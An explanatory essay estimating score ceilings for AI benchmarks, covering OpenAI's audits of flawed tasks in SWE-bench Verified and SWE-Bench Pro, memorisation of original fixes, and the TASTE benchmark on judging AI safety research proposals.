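SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 real software problems and grades each fix by running tests. Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI found serious flaws in about 82 of the problems (59.4%). One problem's tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another problem's tests check three repairs, but its description covers only one.

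If the other 418 problems are sound, a solver that fails all the flawed ones would score 83.6%. It is reasonable to assume that their tests are not too strict, because o3 consistently passed the 362 problems that OpenAI left out of the audit. By this estimate, the best model was less than three points from the limit.

However, models do not always fail the flawed problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from later release notes. OpenAI also found that each of the three models it probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks.

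If all 31 were among the 82 flawed problems, a model with that knowledge could reach 89.8%. A model that scored 80.9%, including those 31, would look close to the 83.6% limit but would have solved only about 89% of the sound problems.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation. Of the 731 public tasks, AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best pass rate had already reached 80.3%, which is above the 70% limit this estimate would suggest.

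Even if the model with that score solved every sound task, it must also have passed about 75 of the roughly 219 broken ones. Weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, explain part of this. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. These tasks don't lower a perfect solver's score, so leaving them out of the broken count raises the limit to 75.3% by the engineers' count and 76.7% by the agents' count.

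Both figures are below the model's score of 80.3%, so the model passed at least 26 tasks that the auditors considered unfair to solvers. It may have guessed unstated requirements from the surrounding code or remembered the original fix. Some of the tasks may also have been difficult rather than unfair. The two reviews differed by 49 tasks, which changes the estimated limit by almost seven points, so a ceiling based on an audit is also uncertain.

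### Expert judgements of research proposals

Some benchmarks have neither an objective answer key nor enough data for a neighbour method. *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The benchmark has 92 pairs made from 50 proposals. (It is unrelated to the graphic design dataset of the same name.)

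With so few pairs, neighbours would be far apart. Even in ten dimensions, the typical squared distance between them would be about four times as large as in a dataset of 100,000 pairs. Each proposal also appears in 3.7 pairs on average, so the closest neighbours would often share a proposal and sometimes the researcher who scored it. When they share both, their labels could agree because that researcher disliked that proposal.

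Baig and colleagues instead checked the labels against other researchers' scores. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Each benchmark label comes from one researcher who was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. For the human figure, Baig and colleagues sampled a score for each proposal from the two researchers who had not discussed their scores with that researcher. The sampled scores favoured the same proposal as the label 77% of the time, over 85 pairs of proposals.

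They think this slightly underestimates human performance, because the two sampled scores can come from people who use the scale differently. A summary by Baig and colleagues gives 83% for the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals. The sampled scores are predictions made from the proposals' text, so the accuracy ceiling is at least about 77%, though the small sample makes this uncertain. The top of the Cover–Hart range would be 86.7%, but that calculation requires two labels produced in the same way, and here only one was selected for confidence.

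The selection made a large difference. Before discussion or filtering, researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs from the same prompt, which would put the ceiling between 53% and 62%. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the August 2026 tests, scored 60% on the benchmark. That is 17 points below the human figure, but it would have been close to the ceiling on the unfiltered pairs.

Fable 5 was less accurate when both proposals answered the same prompt. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which means that it got only about four of the 18 same-prompt pairs right. On those 18 pairs, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the prompt more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.
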